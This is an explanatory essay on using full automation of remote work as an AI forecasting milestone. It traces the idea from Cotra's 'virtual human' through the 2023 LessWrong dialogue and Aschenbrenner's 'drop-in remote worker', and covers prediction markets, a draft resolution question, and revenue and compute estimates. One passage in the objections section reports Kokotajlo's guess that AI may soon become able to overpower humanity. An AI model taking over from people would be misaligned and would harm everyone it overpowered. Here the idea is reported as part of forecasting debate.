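# Full automation of remote work as a milestone in AI forecasting

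## What the milestone means and where it came from

Full automation of remote work is a milestone that some AI forecasters use in place of the more familiar "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). It is the point at which AI can do all, or a stated share such as 99%, of the work people can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental work, but there is no agreed test for it, so two people can both forecast "AGI by 2030" and mean different events. One might mean a program that answers hard questions as well as an expert, and the other an economy in which firms can run without office staff.

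Published forecasts of AGI differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they define AGI differently. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran an essay contest that defined AGI as something like AI able to do nearly every valuable task for no more than a human would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied that definition literally, so even a plainly superhuman AI would not count if it was expensive to run. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, wrote that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". An AI that could do an AI researcher's job at enormous cost could fairly count as AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense but not under the definition Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

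Forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Without these criteria, it makes little sense to compare people's median forecasts, the dates by which they each think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

A bookkeeper who works from home for a chain of shops might receive invoices by email, enter them in accounting software, call suppliers about any that look wrong, and send the owner a monthly report. Her work is automatable once an AI could take over her logins and do all of this acceptably. It is automated only when the owner hands it over to an AI, which might happen years later or never. Her job is fully remote, while a bookkeeper who does the same work at a desk behind the shop has a remotable job, meaning it could be done remotely but isn't.

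### Before the remote-work question

An early form of the AI remote worker appears in an attempt to forecast a vaguer milestone, transformative AI, which is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when it would arrive. Her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) asked for comments on the work from readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. When Daniel Filan interviewed her in May 2021 for his podcast AXRP, she said transformative AI would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Filan pointed out that this definition doesn't specify what the program looks like or what it does. Cotra agreed. She had wanted a definition that captured the impact and avoided arguments over whether an AI has feelings or is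 a single program, but this made it less concrete.

Cotra needed a more definite picture to make an estimate, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) described two kinds of AI model that could each speed up growth this much on its own. One would "automate a wide swathe of jobs". The other would act as an automated scientist or engineer and speed up the development of some other transformative technology. A job-automating model would have to be a fairly close substitute for an arbitrary human, and Cotra inferred that it would probably need to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do.

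In the 2021 interview, Cotra explicitly limited the idea to remote work by asking Filan to imagine a "virtual human" who could do the range of things "a human worker could do remotely", about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. This description includes most of the later milestone, along with conditions on price and speed that later versions tend to drop.

Cotra used the virtual human as a reference point for a calculation. If a virtual human would be enough to transform the economy, then the computing power of the human brain is a rough guide to the size of model needed. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 floating point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) per second. She divided this by ten because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, then multiplied it by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. The resulting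 model would need about ten times as much computing power as the brain. Training it would take very roughly 10^31 to 10^38 operations on her main assumptions. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computing and got a median of about 2050, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. That median is not a forecast for remote work. She thought a virtual human "sufficient if not quite necessary" for the transformation, so on her reasoning transformative AI could come before AI can do everything a remote worker does.

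Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, came closer to the later question. His Open Philanthropy report on how fast AI might take off defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" allows for changes to engineering and workflows, provided that organisations would profit from making them and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson also told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that once AI had made the staff of DeepMind and OpenAI about five times as productive, it would not be long before AI could do their jobs entirely, at least for staff who can "work remotely and do their work from a computer".

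### The 2023 forecasting question

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, hosted a three-hour written conversation, *AI Timelines* (2023), among the forecasters Cotra, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. To keep the discussion grounded, Habryka asked them when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as now, and in which year AI would be able to "replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". He took the second question from a slide deck on AI forecasting that Cotra had shared.

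Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (around 2027), Cotra's was 13 (around 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (around 2063). These are dates for when the work becomes "automatable", the word Habryka used in his table of the answers, so the milestone could be reached even if employers had kept most of their remote staff.

Habryka described both questions as "very far from a perfect operationalization of AI risk", and he thought that most people, asked simply for their "timelines", would name an earlier date than they would for either one. He wanted wording just good enough to show where the three participants disagreed, and it seems to have done that. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred a weaker endpoint than she did. Since both had answered the same question about jobs, that preference could not easily explain the nine years between their answers, though she doubted that anyone could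 completely remove its influence. She also spoke of "remotable jobs", a larger class than the fully remote jobs in Habryka's question, so the participants were not following the wording very strictly.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both based their forecasts on computing power. He thought the necessary training was a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) smaller than she did, largely because they disagreed about how much practice on long tasks an AI needs. Kokotajlo expected developers to train mostly on very short tasks, with a "cherry on top" of long ones. He guessed that an AI trained on a hundred trillion examples of predicting the next moment would need only a hundred million long tasks, or fewer, each lasting a million seconds (eleven or twelve days).

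By 2023 Cotra had come to mostly agree with this view. But she thought language models were still poor at learning new things from material in their context, and behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. She expected overcoming these weaknesses to take more scale or tinkering, though she thought neither was fatal. She argued that when the choice is between four years and more than four, almost any doubt favours the longer timeline.

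Kokotajlo answered with the example of a remote engineer who thinks at ten times human speed. GPT-4 was already good at coding, and he could not see ten years of progress between it and such an engineer. He estimated that his own team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with one. Cotra replied that a ten-year gap seemed about right to her, because she had consistently overestimated the economic value of impressive laboratory results since 2020.

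Erdil's doubts were about the method. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think a compute-based model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. If so, he would more or less accept Cotra's date. If the model was importantly wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on much longer timescales. Cotra objected that, on the record so far, progress had depended more on computing power than on missing insights. Erdil accepted the record but not the conclusion, since he would expect more computing to make AI more interesting even in a world where it never led to AGI. His position is hard to argue against because he was allowing for an obstacle that nobody had named yet, so Kokotajlo could not offer a remedy for it as he could for the obstacles Cotra named.

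Habryka's question had no resolution criteria, and a conversation could manage without them. The prediction markets that later took up the milestone could not.

### Later uses of the idea

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave the idea a catchier name, the "drop-in remote worker". *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay, describes an AI agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like any new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and independently completes big projects that would take a person weeks. Firms have to rebuild their workflows around weaker AI, but they could assign a drop-in worker to existing jobs. Aschenbrenner thought that this tedious rebuilding might take longer than developing the drop-in worker, so much of the economic value could arrive in something of a jump once that worker was available.

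Aschenbrenner believed that the chatbots of 2024 already had much of the raw ability, and that developers needed to "unhobble" them, his word for removing avoidable limits on how models can use their ability. One limit was that the models didn't know the workplace. He compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit five minutes into the job, and suggested that models with a very long context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) could catch up by reading the company's documents and message history.

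Models were also limited in how long they could think, because they could use only hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, before losing track of the problem. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, as he assumed, that equals a few minutes of work, and millions of tokens would equal several months. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might teach models to plan and correct their errors over millions of tokens. The worker would also have to use a computer as people do, joining video calls and operating ordinary applications.

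Aschenbrenner got the date by extending trends in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the savings from better algorithms. He estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 factors of ten from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He expected another 3 to 6 in the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, a 100,000-fold increase. The earlier jump had taken models from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a bright high-school student, so he argued that a second jump of that size would plausibly take them to expert level, and that unhobbling would then let them work as colleagues.

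The counting is the firmer part of this argument. The step from 100,000 times more effective compute to a competent employee depends on the comparison with schoolchildren, and Aschenbrenner conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". It also depends on the unhobbling gains, which he found hard to measure on the same scale as the other gains. He allowed for large error bars, in part because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

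Critics objected that *Situational Awareness* shifts between definitions of AGI, and it does. In one place, AGI means models as smart as "PhDs or experts" that work alongside people. In another, it can automate "basically all cognitive jobs", which Aschenbrenner explains as every job people could do remotely. Near the end of the chapter, he complains that others water down the term and says he means a system able to do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

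He defends this in the same passage by arguing that automating AI research is enough, because the automated researchers would soon remove any remaining obstacles to automating everything else. That prediction could fail: AI might replace research engineers in 2027 and still be unable to do much other remote work, in which case AGI would have arrived by one of his descriptions but not by another. He pictured AGI as a drop-in remote worker, but he gave no percentage of jobs and no rule for deciding whether it had arrived.

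In an Epoch AI article written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Matthew Barnett used that model to sort job tasks into remote and non-remote. He defined remote work as work that a person can do "entirely from home" with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. He set physical work aside because robotics had progressed slowly. Capable virtual assistants already existed, but a robot that could clean an ordinary suburban house still looked years away, so AI might take over much knowledge work well before it took over physical jobs. Other economic work on AGI does not separate remote from physical work. Restrepo (2025), for example, assumes that AGI makes it feasible for computers to do all economically valuable work.

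Barnett asked how much the economy would grow if remote work were automated, and concluded that the gains would be very large. He had to define remote work, but he didn't need to predict when it would be automated or specify how to tell that it had been. He defined it by tasks instead of whole jobs, reasoning that automation rarely makes an entire occupation obsolete at once. This definition covers the many remote tasks done by a bookkeeper who spends one morning a month counting stock in the shop, while a question about fully remote jobs would exclude her.

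## Wording a question that can be settled

### The milestone beside definitions of AGI

Before anyone can settle a question about remote work, the forecaster has to make many choices, such as whether a bookkeeper who spends a morning in the stockroom counts as a remote worker. The forecaster first has to decide whether to ask about remote work at all, since several published definitions of AGI could serve instead.

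In 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Checking whether AI meets this definition would require comparing it with people across the whole economy, including physical work. On the estimates below, remote work is less than half of US work, so an AI that did all remote work but no other work would probably fall short of "most". The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, object that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world, but people use it as if it described an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, which can't be settled in a laboratory.

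Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". He means a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can use a computer in every way a person working virtually can. It would work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. An observer could count the copies and time them, but there is no agreed way to test whether the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

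In trying to make Amodei's forecast checkable, Ryan Greenblatt had to use a version of the remote-work milestone. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he translated the forecast into claims that powerful AI could automate virtually all AI research, the remote part of scientific research at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

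*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that is much easier to check. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and anyone can give an AI the tests. GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that they don't measure job know-how and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. An AI could lose marks for failing to keep a musical beat, which they test, and still be good at accounting.

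Whether AI counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definitions and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. The remote-work milestone is also defined economically, so settling it requires the same kind of evidence.

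Such evidence is easier to find for remote work because somebody already checks the work. The shop owner reads the monthly report and complains if it's wrong, and a client who dislikes a design can refuse to pay for it. The milestone also doesn't require forecasters to predict progress in robotics. People who otherwise disagree widely can answer the same question, as Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did in 2023.

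Forecasters can't count on people to share a meaning of AGI, even when somebody defines it for them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought it would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they backed off and asked what AGI really means. They had apparently been answering about a much less capable AGI than the one the moderator described.

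### Choosing the words

A question about remote work can be about when AI could do the work or when it actually does it. Actual automation shows up in payrolls and employment statistics, so a forecaster can look it up, but its date depends on laws, habits and managers as well as on AI. Asking when the work becomes automatable keeps the question about AI and should give an earlier date, but somebody has to run a test to settle it.

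Question writers can easily overlook the choice between fully remote jobs and remotable jobs, which people could do from home. Employers know which of their jobs are fully remote, but that group shrinks whenever a large firm orders its staff back to the office, even though the work is the same. Using remotable jobs avoids this dependence on office policy, but someone has to judge which jobs qualify.

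Like Cotra, other participants in the 2023 dialogue moved from one wording to the other. In the comments under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo described the forecast as being about 99% of "remotable 2023 tasks". On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Erdil remembered it as a question about any job that "could in principle be done remotely", and did not mention 99%. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a new forecast for "full automation of remote work".

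These wordings cover very different amounts of work. In a study from the pandemic, the economists Dingel and Neiman found that 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. They classified occupations using survey answers about working conditions from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, such as whether people in an occupation rarely use email or mostly work outdoors.

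For Epoch AI, Barnett used GPT-4o to label tasks from the same database, and he checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. About 34% of tasks were labelled remote, which looks close to Dingel and Neiman's figure. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 18% had all of their top three. Barnett suggests that the pandemic had lowered people's standards for what they could do adequately from home. For example, a video appointment with a doctor may be worse than a visit, but it is acceptable when the clinic is shut. His figures also appear to count each occupation once, however many people work in it, so they aren't strictly comparable with a share of jobs.

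Barnett's numbers also show how much the answer depends on whether the question is about jobs or tasks. He had good reasons to count tasks, but an AI might do every task on a list it is given and still be unable to do the job, because part of the job is noticing what needs doing.

Forecasters seem to think about jobs and tasks very differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. It told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

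Grace and colleagues don't know why the two forecasts are 69 years apart. One possible cause is that the researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. A similar gap appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it probably isn't a fluke. The way of asking for a date also mattered. Researchers who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

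The question also needs to specify what percentage of jobs AI must be able to do. If it says "all", one unusual job can delay the answer for decades. A threshold of 99% avoids this but is still demanding. One commenter on the 2023 dialogue argued that to meet it, AI would need to complete software projects that take a skilled person a week. Such projects might be under 1% of remote work, but jobs needing at least that much ability are surely more than 1%. The argument is weaker at 90%, which also requires a much smaller test. To be 95% confident that AI can do at least 99% of jobs, an examiner would need to see it succeed at about 300 randomly chosen jobs without a failure. For a 90% threshold, 29 jobs would be enough.

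The question should also specify which year's jobs it covers. If it covers the jobs that exist when it resolves, the answer could be no even if AI had taken over everything remote workers did in 2026, because people could have moved on to new remote work. That version is informative about employment, but a fixed list of jobs is better for measuring what AI can do.

Cost matters because a developer might show that AI can do a job long before any employer could afford it. The amount of human help matters too. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an employee forecast when AI would manage particular parts of the job on its "first try", which for writing an article included two rounds of comments from colleagues. This seems fair, since human writers get comments as well, but a question has to specify how much help is allowed.

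Some jobs legally require a licensed person. Excluding them from the question removes a delay unrelated to AI's ability, but it also removes a lot of demanding work. A better rule is to let a person provide the legally required signature and test whether AI can do everything else.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the milestone has been reached, and that person may not have access to the best system. Greenblatt expects that employees of AI companies will be able to tell fairly easily whether AI has automated AI research. For other work, he thinks the judgment could be slower and messier, and if a company doesn't release its strongest AI, the public evidence could arrive late. Aguilera Briones recommends that anyone adopting a definition check who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, and who is allowed to change the rules.

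### Two prediction markets

On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a rough probability. Manifold, where users bet play money, has had two markets on versions of this milestone.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz created the Manifold question *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* It resolves to yes if, by December 24, 2027, the public knows that somebody has built a system that "roughly equates to" the worker in Aschenbrenner's essay or is more capable. The system still counts if a company uses it only internally. Mowshowitz will defer to Aschenbrenner if he says whether this has happened, and will otherwise use his own judgment. In December 2024 the market's probability was 61%.

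Counting internal systems makes sense for a question about capability. But traders pointed out that the wording doesn't say whether an AI that can only do a software engineer's job would be enough, or whether it must be able to do any remote job. One asked whether a demonstration or a service for hire would count, or only the replacement of half of all knowledge workers. Another noted that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction. A trader who replied put the chance at about 60%, but would have lowered it to about 50% if Mowshowitz were the only judge. Aschenbrenner's definitions of AGI have also shifted, so it's hard to predict which standard he would apply.

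A user named Young created the other market, *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, on Manifold. It covers remote jobs that the law doesn't reserve for people, and its deadline is January 1, 2027. It resolves yes only if commercially available AI systems have fully automated every such job, firms have deployed those systems at scale, and no part of these jobs still requires a human. The price was 6% in July 2025 and still 6% that September, with only 19 traders.

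A single remaining job that needs a person is enough to resolve this market to no, and a yes is almost impossible because somebody would have to show that no such job exists anywhere. The market will almost certainly resolve to no within weeks, and nobody will learn from that whether AI can do 5% of remote work or 95%. A yes in Mowshowitz's market, by contrast, would be interesting, but traders can't be sure what would make it resolve that way.

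Other Manifold markets avoid both problems by using a published score. *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* depends on a public leaderboard for a benchmark of remote projects, where the standard is whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work. *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* by the end of 2026 also has rules for which AI systems count and for what happens if a new version replaces the benchmark. These questions are easy to settle, but they are about a benchmark's set of projects, which is not the same as a job.

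### A draft question

The following draft keeps Habryka's focus on fully remote jobs and adds the rules his question lacked.

> **In what year will AI first pass a three-month trial in at least 90% of a fixed sample of fully remote jobs, and in what year will it first pass in at least 99%?** Before forecasting opens, a survey firm draws 500 jobs at random from those that people in the United States did entirely remotely in 2026, giving every such worker the same chance of selection. The firm records each job's duties, software and full cost to the employer, and keeps examples of the work. In each trial, the AI takes over the job's accounts for three months, with the documents, training and feedback that a new employee would get and no other human help. Where the law requires a licensed person, that person may sign the work but may not correct it. If the job no longer exists, the organisers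 reconstruct it from the records. The AI passes if experienced people in the same occupation review the work and agree that a reasonable employer would keep the AI on, and if it cost no more than the employee. After a failure it may try once more from the beginning. Any AI counts, including unreleased systems, provided that outsiders run the trial. Different systems may take different jobs, but all the trials must fall within the same twelve months. Three people named in advance, with no financial stake in AI and no bet on the question, settle disputes. If nobody has run the trial, they may resolve the question from other published evidence, but only unanimously.

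The question allows a second attempt because people fail trial periods too. Suppose one in twenty competent recruits fails through bad luck. An AI exactly as good as those recruits would fail about 25 of the 500 jobs at the first attempt, and would be very unlikely to reach 99%. With a second attempt, it would fail only one or two.

The sample is large enough for the 90% threshold but a little small for 99%. An AI that could do 98% of all fully remote jobs would still have about a one in fifteen chance of passing at least 495 of the 500 jobs the firm drew. The draft also leaves out the remote work within mixed jobs, so it covers less than the full milestone. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because it avoids arguments over what people could do from home.

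The draft's biggest weakness is that someone has to pay for the trials, which add up to 125 years of one person's work. Many employers would also refuse to give an untested AI access to their customers' data. If the employers who agreed had work that was simpler or less confidential than usual, the result would be too favourable to AI. The three judges might therefore have to rely on smaller trials and published evidence, and the outcome would depend more on their judgment than the draft was meant to allow.

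### Objections to the target

The hardest 1% of jobs may still set the date, because a 99% threshold is so close to full automation. Asking forecasters for both a 90% date and a 99% date shows how much the hardest jobs affect each forecast. They hardly matter if the dates are two years apart, but they matter more than anything else if the dates are twenty years apart. AI researchers are also far less than 1% of remote workers, so AI could pass at 99% and still be unable to do AI research, the job many forecasters care about most.

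Narayanan and Kapoor raise another difficulty when they write that "humans are a moving target". As automation makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks that haven't yet been automated. A fixed list of jobs keeps this shift from postponing the answer forever, but the list will gradually go out of date. If AI passes in 2040, forecasters will learn that it can do the remote work of 2026, but they will need other evidence to say how many people still work remotely.

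Their main objection, which is more serious, is that no threshold of capability brings sudden effects, because firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computers. They are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be drop-in replacements that let firms skip these steps. They also argue that nobody can know whether AI can automate real work until firms have deployed it widely, because a test can't reproduce the messy conditions of a real workplace.

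Trials inside real firms address part of this objection because they test the AI in the messy conditions of actual workplaces. If an AI passed with only the introduction to the job that a new employee gets, that would be strong evidence against the claim that every firm must first rebuild its workflows. But passing wouldn't show that employers would adopt the AI quickly, since laws, customs and caution would remain. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the date when work becomes automatable as the date of mass unemployment, though it doesn't make the question pointless.

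People who fear automated AI research have almost the opposite complaint, that the milestone comes too late to act on. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would first be able to do 99% of remotable tasks, then be able to overpower humanity, and then be able to do 99% of all tasks, including physical ones. Those tasks would actually be automated only after that. He thought AI would probably gain all three abilities in the same year, and possibly in the same month. On that view, a three-month trial might not finish in time for anyone to act on the result.

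AI research might also be automated well before other remote work. A developer with limited computing power has good reason to use it where fast, skilled labour is most valuable, and improving AI is an obvious candidate. By the time AI was applied to the bookkeeper's job, it might be far better than people at research. When Greenblatt sketched a timeline that would fit Anthropic's forecast, he put the full automation of AI research a month before powerful AI, with other fields lagging somewhat behind. Cotra now talks about a still more demanding target, which she credits to Greenblatt: AI that beats the best human experts at remote tasks in every field.

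This objection is right for anyone who needs a warning sign, and they would do better to watch AI research directly. But a forecast can be useful long before the event it predicts. Someone who expects AI to pass the trial in 2029 has reason to prepare now, and if AI research is likely to be automated first, 2029 is also a rough upper limit on the time they have to prepare.

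## Estimating the date and the economic effect

### Revenue as a measure of progress

A trial can show when AI has become able to do remote jobs, but forecasting the date requires extrapolating a trend. Erdil thinks people who expect the milestone within a few years are mostly extrapolating a trend in how impressive AI seems, and nobody knows how impressive AI must be to do all remote work. He considered revenue the most reliable trend available.

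Erdil first estimated how much AI would earn at full automation. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces around a quarter of the world's output, so the same share worldwide would be $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have less work of this kind.

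He then extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes AI chips. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 NVIDIA had been adding a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought that was far too pessimistic, so he chose a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. This gave a median of about 20 years, or 2045, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

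His precedent for a slowdown was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. His claim that any slowdown, whatever its size, would put the date decades away is too strong. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the total is 26 years if the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, 15 years if it falls by 20%, and 10 years if it falls by 10%.

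The $20 trillion threshold is even less reliable, because it is a wage bill and AI may do the work for much less. If several companies sell an AI that can replace a bookkeeper, competition will push its price towards the cost of running it, regardless of the bookkeeper's wage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If AI sold for a tenth of the wages it replaced, full automation would bring in only $2 trillion. The threshold could also be too low, because people might buy far more work if it were cheaper, and AI revenue could then reach $20 trillion while some remote jobs still needed a person.

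OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue measures what customers pay for AI more directly than NVIDIA's does. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), their combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion. Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by the end of that month (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, EconoTimes, 2026). Annualised figures can overstate a growing company's revenue, but Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (*Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, Wheatley, 2026), or $67 billion a year.

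Together the two companies earn about $131 billion a year, so reaching $20 trillion would take just over seven doublings. The table repeats Erdil's calculation from that starting point, so its dates are new and not his. The fivefold growth rate comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which describes it as the recent pace of the leading developers.

| Growth in revenue | Reaches $2 trillion | Reaches $20 trillion |
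|---|---|---|
| Fivefold every year | mid-2028 | end of 2029 |
| Doubling every year | late 2030 | early 2034 |
| Fivefold at first, slowing by 30% with each doubling | late 2029 | 2039 |

Erdil's method, with his threshold and slowdown, now gives 2039 instead of 2045. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of wages makes the date almost ten years earlier, so the price of AI labour affects the estimate about as much as the slowdown does.

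Some slowdown seems likely. Epoch AI points out that the top developers may soon hold a much larger share of the world's AI computing power. After that, growth in their computing power would depend more closely on how fast the total supply grows. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the supply would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### Is there enough computing power?

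Erdil supported his date with a second estimate. He expects the first AI that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. Once computers can do a task, they usually soon become far cheaper than people at it, but he thinks this advantage is smaller for tasks that human brains evolved to do well. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents carry out.

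If the price of computing keeps falling on trend for 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations per second. Erdil, like Cotra, estimates a human brain's computing power at 10^15 operations per second, so this would be around ten times the power of all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, the equivalent of four million brains.

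The combined computing power of every human brain is an odd benchmark for automating remote work, because most people don't work remotely. Even if a billion people did, matching their brains would take 10^24 operations per second, a hundredth of what Erdil expects in 20 years. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would rise from its late-2024 level to 10^24 operations per second during 2029. Spending probably can't rise fast enough to sustain this growth for long, but computing power is a reason to expect full automation as late as the 2040s only if growth slows sharply or AI needs much more computing power than a brain does.

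Li and Bye counted AI agents instead of making a comparison with the brain. They estimated how many chips manufacturers could build from the memory expected to ship between 2025 and 2027, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running day and night, agents based on the best current models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people.

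There will soon be enough computing power to run AI agents for as many hours as all remote work takes, but counting hours doesn't show whether the agents do the work correctly. Erdil's argument still holds if an AI good enough for every remote job needs far more computing per hour than today's agents. The hardware trend is toward less computing per hour. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer models could use up that saving by thinking for longer.

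Li and Bye also estimated that these agents would generate $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year in revenue if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices. Fivefold growth, however, would bring the leading developers' revenue to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either customers will want far more AI labour than the trend implies, or there will be a glut and prices will fall. In a glut, revenue would be an especially poor measure of how much work AI can do.

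### The route through automated AI research

These estimates assume that AI won't greatly speed up its own development, but Kokotajlo expects it to. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for so much training data would soon disappear.

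The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, calculates that AI's contribution alone has raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup from AI by November 2026. If the recent pace continues without further acceleration, the group's extrapolation gives a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's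 best human researchers and no AI.

Erdil gave three reasons for doubt in 2025. Research is messy and involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. AI research also needs chips for experiments and data from the real world, and shortages of both would soon limit the gains from a huge increase in thinking alone. Finally, many software improvements work only at large scale, so progress in software could stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. He expected explosive growth to come from automating much of the economy and reinvesting the proceeds in chips and factories, so this growth can't make the automation it depends on happen sooner.

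METR's estimate weakens the second reason because it measures overall progress, which accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. If a shortage of chips cancelled the benefit of AI labour, METR would have found little acceleration. But the estimate covers only one company and has a wide range. The shortage should also get worse as AI labour becomes more plentiful, so a 1.7-fold speed-up today is weak evidence that a tenfold speed-up is possible with a fixed supply of chips.

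Erdil has moved somewhat closer to Kokotajlo's view. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold while the stock of chips no more than doubled. By November 2026 he gave a 10–20% chance of a similar event within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

The argument for automated research doesn't require today's AI to be close to doing office work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says it is "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. He thinks current models lack basic learning abilities.

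### Forecasts at the end of 2026

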